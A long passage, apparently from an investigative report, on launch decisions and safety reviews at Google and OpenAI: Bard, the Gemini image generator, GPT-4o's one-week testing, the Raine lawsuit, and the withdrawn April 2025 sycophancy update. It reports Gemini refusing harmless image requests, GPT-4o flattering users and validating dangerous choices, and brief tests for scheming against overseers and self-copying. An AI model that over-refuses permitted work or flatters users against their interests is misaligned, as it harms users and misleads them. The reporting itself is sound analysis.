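Google's earlier practice counts against her. Its AI Test Kitchen, a much smaller experiment with the same family of models, went through several reviews. Google had also described the AI Principles review as the procedure by which reviewers decide whether it should pursue an application, which they cannot do if they cannot recommend against a launch. Google may have changed the rule for experiments after the code red, but it has never published such a change.

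However, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children, which Gennai's own group had to examine. If that is accurate, the two reviewers had no veto over Bard, and Gennai broke no rule by setting their advice aside. Her defense would then hold, but only because Google had no procedure that could have stopped Bard.

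It also doesn't explain why she had to delete the advice. She could have kept the recommendation and noted that it went beyond the reviewers' remit, and the senior leaders could still have ignored it. Instead, they apparently read about many risks without learning from the document that the reviewers thought those risks were too great. Every product has risks, so that judgment was probably the most useful thing the reviewers had to offer. Some of the leaders must have known that staff were unhappy, given how many people had seen the February message, but a complaint on an internal message board is easier to discount than a written finding.

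The recommendation might have made little difference even if it had reached the executives. Walker had already told them the company's priority, and ChatGPT and Bing were open to the public with the same faults. None of these accounts mentions a user harmed by Bard's advice on diving or flying. That is weak evidence of safety, because nobody was counting such cases, but it is consistent with Google's claim that a limited release with disclaimers was an acceptable risk.

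Fox's source made further allegations that no other report supports. Employees worried by Bard's early results asked to examine its training data, the source said, and managers refused because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Teams requested reviews through an online form in a system known as CHAOS. It sent no alerts and set no deadlines unless a team said it was about to launch, and some reviewers had no technical background. Google replied that these were "old claims" reflecting one former employee's view. That is fair for the claims about the form and the training data, but wrong for the edited report, which the *Times* had described a year earlier, citing two people.

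### How much the Bard leaks can prove

Neither news organization published the evaluation at the center of the dispute. The *Times* attributed its account of Gennai's changes to people familiar with the process, which suggests that its reporters had not compared the two versions. Reporters did have a recording, some screenshots and other internal papers, but these are much better evidence of pressure from management and alarm among employees than of what happened to the report.

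The people who leaked had mostly lost the argument. Some may also have resented how Google treated its ethics staff, since it had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in the winter of 2020–21. Such resentment would affect which messages they leaked more than whether the messages were real. Nobody leaked the discussion among the senior leaders who approved Bard, which would show what they had been told and how they responded.

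Together, the leaks and Gennai's reply come closer to identifying a decision-maker than anything about ChatGPT or Bing Chat does. A group of unnamed senior leaders approved Bard based on an analysis that Gennai had revised.

Google moved faster after the launch. The Information reported later in 2023 that lawyers could complete their review of a new Bard feature within a day, and that work which might once have taken a quarter took a week. The pace startled some staff and invigorated others. Fox's source said that Google later folded Gennai's group into compliance and trust-and-safety teams under Walker, and that the focus of risk assessment shifted from how a model might affect users to how it might hurt the business. Employees also told Bloomberg that the company had restricted the mailing lists and channels where they used to voice doubts. Google said it wanted to reduce toxicity, but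 the restrictions may be one reason less leaked about the next launch.

### Pictures of people, February 2024

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president whose division included Google Search, wrote on February 23 that the image generator had launched three weeks earlier, around February 2. Google renamed the chatbot from Bard to Gemini on February 8. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that complaints spread on Wednesday, February 21, although at least one user had posted an example the day before. Google announced on Thursday, February 22, that it was pausing pictures of people. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) gives February 15 as the launch date, which conflicts with Google's account and probably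 refers to a new version of the Gemini model.

When users asked for images of America's Founding Fathers, popes, Vikings and German soldiers of the Second World War, Gemini drew many of them as people of color or as women. It sometimes refused requests for images of white people.

Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the Gemini feature to show a range of people because it wanted to avoid a problem with earlier image generators. They had often drawn people in professional roles as white, and Google's own tests of Imagen in 2022 had found a bias toward lighter skin. The Gemini feature used a successor, Imagen 2. A request for a person walking a dog doesn't specify the person's appearance, so the system has to fill it in, and an untuned system tends to do so the same way each time.

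A request for a US senator of the 1800s doesn't specify race or sex either, but nearly all of those senators were white men. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range," so the system varied race and sex for the senator as it did for the dog walker.

The refusals had a different cause. According to Raghavan, the model became much more cautious "over time" than Google intended and mistook harmless requests for sensitive ones. A user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have received that image. Together, the two faults made the system vary people's race in historical scenes where it was already known and refuse requests that specified it. Many conservatives thought this was politically intentional. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) concluded that nobody at Google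 had set out to produce such pictures, which is much more plausible, since images of racially diverse Nazis would hurt any company's reputation.

Raghavan didn't say what changed "over time," or whether the model grew more cautious before or after February 2. If it happened before, Google's testers could have caught it. If it happened after, Google altered a public product without noticing the effect. He also didn't say whether the tuning involved retraining the model or adding instructions and filters around it, where mistakes are usually quicker to fix. His post covered only images, although users had also caught Gemini's text responses comparing Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. Google cofounder Sergey Brin said soon afterward that the company still did not know why its model "leans left in many cases."

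Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Gemini, admitted the fault but defended the aim, writing on X that Google designed image generation to reflect its users around the world "as part of our AI principles." The tuning that went wrong was therefore based on the same principles that reviewers were supposed to check the product against. A reviewer looking for unfairness to minorities would have found that the team had dealt with it.

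### What the testers had asked for

SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that Google let Gemini draw people only after multiple internal reviews, but did not test every way the feature might produce unexpected results.

No developer could meet that standard, because nobody can test every request, but ordinary testing would almost certainly have found this failure. The requests that embarrassed Google were neither obscure nor malicious, and a tester with a list of fifty well-known historical figures would have seen the problem in an afternoon. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*, quotes Brin as saying that Google "definitely messed up," mostly through "not thorough testing." He was speaking informally at a San Francisco gathering, which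 makes the remark more candid than an official statement, but he did not say whether he had taken part in the decision to launch.

The testers seem to have been looking for the opposite problem. According to *Wired*'s sources, employees who tried an uncensored version of the image generator found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce images of dark-skinned people. They asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether. Android Authority suggests that Google overcorrected in response. That is possible, but Google could equally have tuned for variety before the testers complained. Only the dates of the changes would show which came first.

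The testers had advised blocking pictures of people, as Google had at first done with the original Imagen in 2022. In 2024 Google launched with people included, then imposed the block on February 22, after a scandal over a failure the testers had not foreseen.

The defense of early release applies here too. Google turned the feature off within about two days of the first widely shared complaints, and other kinds of picture remained available. The harm was mainly offense and a loss of trust, along with a $90 billion fall in the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. But fast withdrawal helps less when a company does not look for its own mistakes. The product had been public for nearly three weeks when the complaints spread, and users on X found the fault before Google did.

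### An apology that names nobody

Raghavan wrote that "we" launched the feature and "we" decided to pause it. He explained what had gone wrong in the software but didn't mention reviews, objections or who gave approval. Four days later, on February 27, Pichai wrote to all staff that the chatbot's answers had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable." Semafor published the full note, and Google confirmed it was genuine. NPR also reviewed it (Michigan Public, 2024).

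Pichai promised "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming." The promise to improve launch processes suggests that Google was dissatisfied with them, and it is as close as the company came to admitting that the launch decision was at fault as well as the tuning. But Pichai kept the note general, and he must have expected it to leak, since he was writing to thousands of employees a week into a public scandal. He also promised to "review what happened," but did not say whether anyone outside the company would see the result.

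It is unclear which part of Google was responsible. Google DeepMind, the company's research laboratory, had made Imagen 2. Krawczyk worked on the app, and Raghavan, from the search side, apologized for it. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, announced that pictures of people might return within a few weeks. According to Fox's source, responsibility was also divided at lower levels. The teams working on generative AI and image search answered to different managers from the fairness team, so they could refuse when reviewers asked them to test a product.

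The relationship between the laboratory and the product side was still unsettled in August 2026. By then Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). An engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time, while a Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to its Mountain View headquarters. Critics now blamed Google for releasing its models too slowly rather than too quickly.

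No decision-maker was named, so critics decided for themselves whom to blame. Musk called Krawczyk a "nut" and a big part of why Google's AI was "so racist and sexist," a day after Krawczyk made his X account private. The blogger Ben Thompson called for Pichai to resign. Krawczyk led the product, but no published account shows that he approved its release or overruled the testers who wanted to block pictures of people.

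Later inquiries have not shown who approved the launches. The *Wired* article of March 2025 gives the fullest account of how employees objected, but Android Authority's summary of it does not name anyone who approved either launch. In the same month, the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed Alphabet, as Goba (2025) reported in *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*. Unlike journalists, the committee can demand internal documents, but it asked for communications from or about the executive branch because its chairman, Jim Jordan, suspected the Biden administration of pressing technology companies to censor. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes similar letters to 16 companies, including Alphabet, OpenAI and Microsoft. Such a request would cover a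 memo approving the image generator only if the memo mentioned the government.

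## GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 in employees' accounts and lawsuits

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024. It was the first major model to be reviewed under the company's Preparedness Framework, a kind of review that ChatGPT never faced. Staff tested models for four dangers: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on their own. OpenAI could not release a model that scored "high" on any of these until safeguards lowered the score to "medium." A new Safety Advisory Group received the scores and advised the company's leaders. GPT-4o passed, but the employees who complained objected to the schedule, because the leaders had chosen the launch date before the tests began.

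### One week of tests

*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the May launch date. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the article's three sources, who all asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

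The launch party is weak evidence, though it is the detail people remember, because a company can book a room early and cancel it. It suggests that nobody expected the tests to interfere with the launch. The critics also thought GPT-4o would pass, but they disliked that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told the *Post* that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process." She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously but took the company's side, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said that was enough to complete them. He conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and recalled the team saying "Let's not do it again" afterward.

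His confirmation is stronger evidence than the employees' complaints. They knew the schedule at first hand, but some of them may have had a grievance, as OpenAI was losing safety staff that spring. He was defending the company and gave the same figure, so the single week is one of the better-established facts about any of these launches. But nobody in the article says who picked the date or why, or describes the leaders' discussion of the results.

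### What a bad result would have changed

The preparedness representative said he saw in April how tight the schedule would be and raised it with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the evaluations and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results.

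OpenAI's best defense is that its leaders had decided in advance what would follow a bad test result. No account of ChatGPT's or Bard's launch mentions anything similar. A week with rehearsed tests and evaluators standing by may also reveal more than a month without that preparation.

But under the plan, a bad result would have changed which version of GPT-4o came out, and the launch would still have gone ahead on schedule. Somebody also had to recognize the bad result within days and persuade advisers who had little time to study it. A short review can catch a glaring failure, but it is much worse at handling a score close to the threshold or a test that gives odd results and needs repeating.

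A company can complete a review and still make a decision that is informal in substance. OpenAI had criteria, named reviewers and a scorecard for GPT-4o, but its leaders had in effect already decided whether to release it, and they gave the reviewers a week to answer a narrower question.

Every company sets target dates, and a target is arguably harmless if the company is willing to move it. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features in May to continue safety work on them, so its leaders could delay part of a product. It is unknown whether they would have delayed the rest, because no result forced them to choose.

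### The ratings published in August

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on August 8, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI followed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and rated the model low in three categories and "borderline medium" for persuasion. The overall rating is the highest score in any category, so GPT-4o counted as medium, and the framework allowed its release.

The low ratings look sound. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19 percent of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1 percent of the professional ones. In 100 trials, it never completed a task that a model would need to copy itself and keep running. For persuasion, OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall but did better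 in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough to cross a threshold OpenAI had set beforehand.

In September 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported employees' accounts of rushed releases and inadequate safety testing, according to a short Slashdot summary, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024). The *Journal* also reported that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. This may be the same result as in the system card. If the "standard" was the line between low and medium, GPT-4o crossed it narrowly and OpenAI could still release it. If the score rose only after May 13, the advisers had recommended a rating based on incomplete results. OpenAI wrote that it ran a "final sweep" of tests before the launch but did not date the persuasion tests, so the card doesn't show whether the score rose afterward.

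Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low, and OpenAI later removed it from the framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake. But a safety researcher at another organization thought OpenAI could handle the risk through its terms of service, because persuasion is hard to measure before a release.

Some of the outside testing also came after the launch. More than 100 external red teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June, about six weeks past the launch, though much of their work concerned spoken conversation, which OpenAI had not yet released. Two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model only after the public had its text version. METR gave it 86 long tasks and found no significant gain over GPT-4. Apollo tested whether it could scheme against its overseers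 and thought it unlikely to do so catastrophically. OpenAI's hurried week of testing therefore probably reached the right conclusion about catastrophic risks, but nobody outside the company could confirm it in time to affect the launch.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that Altman had moved up the model's launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

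The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, contains a fuller account. The lawyers make these claims "upon information and belief," a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs believe them but do not know them firsthand.

| Claim about the launch | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Altman learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14 and moved GPT-4o forward to May 13 | The lawyers cite no source. The *Post* reported only that leaders had set a May date |
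| OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into one week | OpenAI's own representative confirmed the week. The *Post* did not report that OpenAI had planned on months |
| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming | The *Post* reported complaints from employees but no ruling by Altman. The lawyers cite neither a document nor a witness |
| The rushed launch drove out Ilya Sutskever | He resigned the day after it, but he had been absent since Altman's return in November 2023 |
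| William Saunders, a research engineer, saw a pattern of rushed safety work | He did say so, but he had resigned in February 2024, before these tests |

In a press release on the site of Tech Justice Law, a group that brings similar cases, the family's lawyers said they expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release and that Sutskever quit over it. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeat the claim that Altman "personally overruled his safety team," along with the remark about the party. All three complaints quote the same anonymous employee, so the two newer suits don't add another witness to these claims.

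A larger difficulty for the plaintiffs is that staff spent the week testing whether the model could help with hacking or weapons, persuade people politically or act autonomously. Those tests would not have shown how it responds to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation, and running them for six months probably would not have either.

The lawyers have a better argument about the design of the tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a comparison in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions made in a single question and 73.5 percent on those made over several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions before its launch, which goes too far, because external red teamers held longer conversations with it from their second phase onward. OpenAI's scored evaluations may still have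 used single questions. The weakness was foreseeable after Bing Chat's trouble with long sessions in February 2023. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions."

The complaint also covers OpenAI's written guidelines for ChatGPT, which the company replaced on May 8, five days before the launch, with a document called the Model Spec. The lawyers argue that the old guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, while the new ones forbade it to "change or quit the conversation." Both documents are public, so the change is firmer evidence than anything about Altman's orders. But the old rule covered content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm, not every mention of it, and the new rule also called for ChatGPT to provide crisis resources and encourage users to seek support. It would be more useful to know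 whether anyone tested GPT-4o against the new rule in those five days.

The chain of events linking the launch to the death is also long. Raine began using ChatGPT regularly four months after the launch, and OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in February 2025. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too flattering, but OpenAI was apologizing for an update it released two weeks after Raine died.

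### OpenAI's answer and the state of the cases

In its first court response, in November 2025, OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors going back years. It also blamed misuse of the product. In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats.

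None of this deals with the launch date. Times of AI reports an argument that comes closer, which is that GPT-4o went through extensive mental-health evaluations before release. If so, OpenAI should have dated results, which would be far more useful to a court than the party invitations. The published system card has only a short passage on emotional reliance. In early testing, OpenAI saw users write messages such as "This is our last day together," thought these cases seemed harmless, and said it would study the matter further.

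Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco ordered the coordination of the California cases at the end of January 2026 and paused them until a trial judge took over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Coordination lets the plaintiffs share the work of obtaining documents from OpenAI, but it does not decide whether their claims are true. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits on October 16, 2026. A separate suit over a murder-suicide is also going ahead after OpenAI failed to stop it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

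### From months to days

Held had promised more time for testing, but nine months later, in April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had less. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that once took several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of a news article on the report. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, while some now had less than a week for a new model. One current tester called this "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

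The complaints concerned how OpenAI tested its models as well as how long it spent. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to specialized tests for dangerous uses, in which staff retrain a model on custom data to see how much harm it could do. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on the newer o3-mini, for example, gave such a result only for GPT-4o. A former employee also criticized testing "checkpoints," unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version released to the public.

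OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The point about automation is reasonable, since a few days of automated tests can cover more than weeks of manual work. The six months for GPT-4 also make its testing look more thorough than it was, because OpenAI spent part of that time making the model safer, and Microsoft gave Bing users early versions before the six months ended. But faster tools don't resolve the complaint about retraining, because OpenAI had not done the retraining tests on its newer models.

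The pressure had not eased by July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some outside testers had days to study a model instead of the weeks they used to have. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and hit usage limits before they could run large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies grant this access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side." This gives testers a reason to complain less in public than in private.

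Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable model could do harm inside the company before launch. Earlier tests would also give reviewers some results before the company commits to a launch date.

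## The withdrawn ChatGPT update of April 2025 in OpenAI's own post-mortem

OpenAI updates the model inside ChatGPT far more often than it launches a new one. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model's release, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI finished rolling out one of these updates on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because ChatGPT had started to praise almost anything its users wrote. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when that goes against the facts or the users' interests.

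OpenAI explained the update in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback." Willison (2025) found that explanation "relatively thin," but he was delighted with the longer post of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of a good post-mortem of a service outage. No other developer in these cases has come as close to publishing the reasoning behind a launch decision.

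### The checks before an update

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. Engineers try many small changes separately, combine them into a single candidate, and run four kinds of checks on it.

In offline evaluations, which involve no users, staff score the candidate's answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math and coding, and also rate its personality and general usefulness. In hands-on checks, which staff call "vibe checks," experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to the candidate and judge whether it comes across as helpful and respectful. Safety evaluations mainly test what a malicious user could get out of it, but also cover its answers to questions about suicide or health. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares it with the old version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices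 between pairs of answers, and usage.

Of these, only the safety evaluations could clearly block a launch. OpenAI also measured how often models made things up or deceived people, but it mostly used the results to track progress over time. It kept its heaviest checks, such as red teaming, for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, so an update to a year-old model was unlikely to get them. Its description of the process includes no rule for a candidate that the designers disliked but that had passed everything else.

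### How users' approval produced flattery

As with the first ChatGPT, part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's answers. Each signal stands for something OpenAI wants, such as accuracy, safety, compliance with its Model Spec or user satisfaction, and engineers decide how heavily to weight it.

Suppose a user asks about a business plan that is bound to lose money. One answer points out the mistake in the sums, and another calls the plan brilliant. A reward signal for accuracy favors the correction, but the user may well give the praise a thumbs-up. As long as accuracy counts for much more than user approval, the model learns to point out mistakes. If engineers add another signal that rewards approval, the model can learn over many conversations to flatter users instead, even though nobody intended this.

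The April update added a signal of this kind, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check," but it didn't say what that signal was. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. In its early assessment, the company said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

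John Schulman, who had pushed for ChatGPT's release in 2022, suggested a more general cause in a remark quoted by the newsletter Interconnects. He thought sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. Someone comparing two opinions of a business plan has less reason to prefer the flattering one if the plan is a stranger's.

OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences for much longer than its post suggests. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*), reports that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization," or LUPO. Prerelease versions with a lot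 of this training were hardly better at science or reasoning in internal tests, but users seemed to love them on LM Arena, a public website where people compare models without knowing which is which. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. The thumbs data therefore seems to have pushed GPT-4o further in a direction it already leaned, which casts doubt on how well anything had been holding sycophancy in check.

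### The testers and the scores

The *New York Times* investigated the same period, interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

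OpenAI agrees that the scores were good, but some of the designers who had talked to the candidate model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. The company chose the scores over what it called the "subjective flags of the expert testers." A week later it wrote that this had been "the wrong call."

The insiders who doubted the update were right, but OpenAI had plausible reasons to release it. Users measurably preferred it, the objections rested on a few designers' taste, and the company had learned from ChatGPT's launch how badly insiders could misjudge the public.

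The scores deserved less trust than they got, because the A/B test largely measured users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the update to win. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on such a test. The offline evaluations could have provided an independent check, but none of those that counted toward a launch measured sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own Model Spec included the instruction "don't be sycophantic." Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

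The number of people who return every day is hard to interpret too. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *Times* that the company tracks it because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." But in the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone. Still, it means that a rise in daily visits could be good or bad news. OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process.

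A test for sycophancy might not have stopped the launch either. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests," and then asked what those tests would have shown. A score somewhat worse than the previous version's would have needed interpreting, as the designers' doubts did. With no rule to block the launch, the same people would have weighed that score against the same positive user feedback.

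### Four days in public

OpenAI and the *Times* give compatible dates for the release and its withdrawal.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Altman and other leaders receive emails from people who describe incredible conversations with ChatGPT, and he asks staff to look into them |
| Late March | OpenAI releases the previous version of GPT-4o, known internally as GG |
| Thursday, April 24 | The rollout of HH begins |
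| Friday, April 25 | HH reaches all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes the hidden instructions that steer it |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes its short explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes the longer one |

OpenAI recovered quickly. Google's image generator had run for nearly three weeks before complaints about it spread. But OpenAI expanded the update from a small trial to everyone within about a day, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the rollout had taken a week, the complaints would probably have come from a fraction of that number.

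OpenAI conceded that it had communicated badly, writing that it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Yet on April 25 Altman posted on X that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality." The company may have meant that it had published no proper explanation. Altman's post presented the personality change as an improvement, although some of OpenAI's designers had doubted it.

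OpenAI said that GG, the version it restored, gave "more balanced responses." That is probably true in comparison with HH, but Altman himself had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding by going back further. A later *Wall Street Journal* article, syndicated by To Vima, also reported that the restored version remained sycophantic. The rollback was therefore also a launch decision. OpenAI accepted some sycophancy to keep the better technical performance, and neither of its posts explains that choice.

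Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, saw a danger in this kind of fault. VentureBeat (2025) quotes him as saying that people were talking about GPT-4o only because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant." GG, which flattered less obviously, stayed in use.

### Who chose to ship it

OpenAI's posts refer to the people who made the decision only as "we." The *Times* reports that Nick Turley, by then the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and that the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for his team. It describes the decision itself only by saying that "performance metrics won out over vibes." Turley may have overseen the update without having the final say, and no published account shows him or Altman overruling the designers. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who was accountable for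 authorizing the release, and the two newspapers' later investigations didn't answer the question.

The accounts also conflict over what the designers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that the team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language, which describes sycophancy whether or not anyone used the word. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's statement may still be literally true if that discussion was outside the official testing. If the discussion was before April 25, though, "slightly off" understates what the designers had told their colleagues.

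A smaller disagreement concerns the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects." The system message is the hidden instructions OpenAI changed on the Sunday night. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, told Reddit users that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using feedback, and that system messages are too blunt a tool to control a trait like disagreeing gracefully. Both the instructions and the training may have contributed, but the longer post lists the instructions only as part of the fix.

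The most important omission from OpenAI's post-mortem is growth. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but in explaining its decision it said only that users liked the model. The employees who spoke to the *Times* said users also came back more often. According to the article Low reposted, staff could follow GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards, and one person who worked on the model called the increase from user signals "a 'wow' bump." Nobody has reported that growth came up when OpenAI decided on HH, but it would be surprising if the people weighing the scores against the testers' judgment hadn't known what the scores meant for the business.

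### Harm to users

OpenAI admitted that the update encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised concerns about mental health, but it gave no cases or numbers. The public examples are mostly users' screenshots. ChatGPT suggested that one user put $30,000 into a business selling excrement on a stick. When another said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. Some of these users were joking or testing the chatbot, including one who VentureBeat says was only pretending to have paranoid delusions. Their screenshots are good evidence of what ChatGPT would have told someone in a real crisis, but they don't show that anybody acted on its advice.

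Most of the evidence of serious harm concerns the months before and after HH was available. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. They didn't sort the cases by version, but HH was available for only about four days. Adam Raine died before its release. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks of Ontario, dates the start of his delusions to May, after the rollback. These cases suggest that more of the danger came from the versions OpenAI kept than from the update it withdrew.

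People still dispute how much harm GPT-4o did. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many people in a population that large would have had such symptoms anyway, and the company argues that AI's causal role is unsettled. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because far more people are prone to delusional thinking. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, but people who had good experiences have no reason to contact such a group. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

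### The promises and what came after

OpenAI's main promise on May 2 was to treat problems with a model's behavior, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to stop a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals," even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the designers' doubts about HH could have been enough to block its release. The company also promised to add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase, give hands-on checks more weight, and explain even small updates along with their known limitations. Its earlier post had promised users a choice of personalities.

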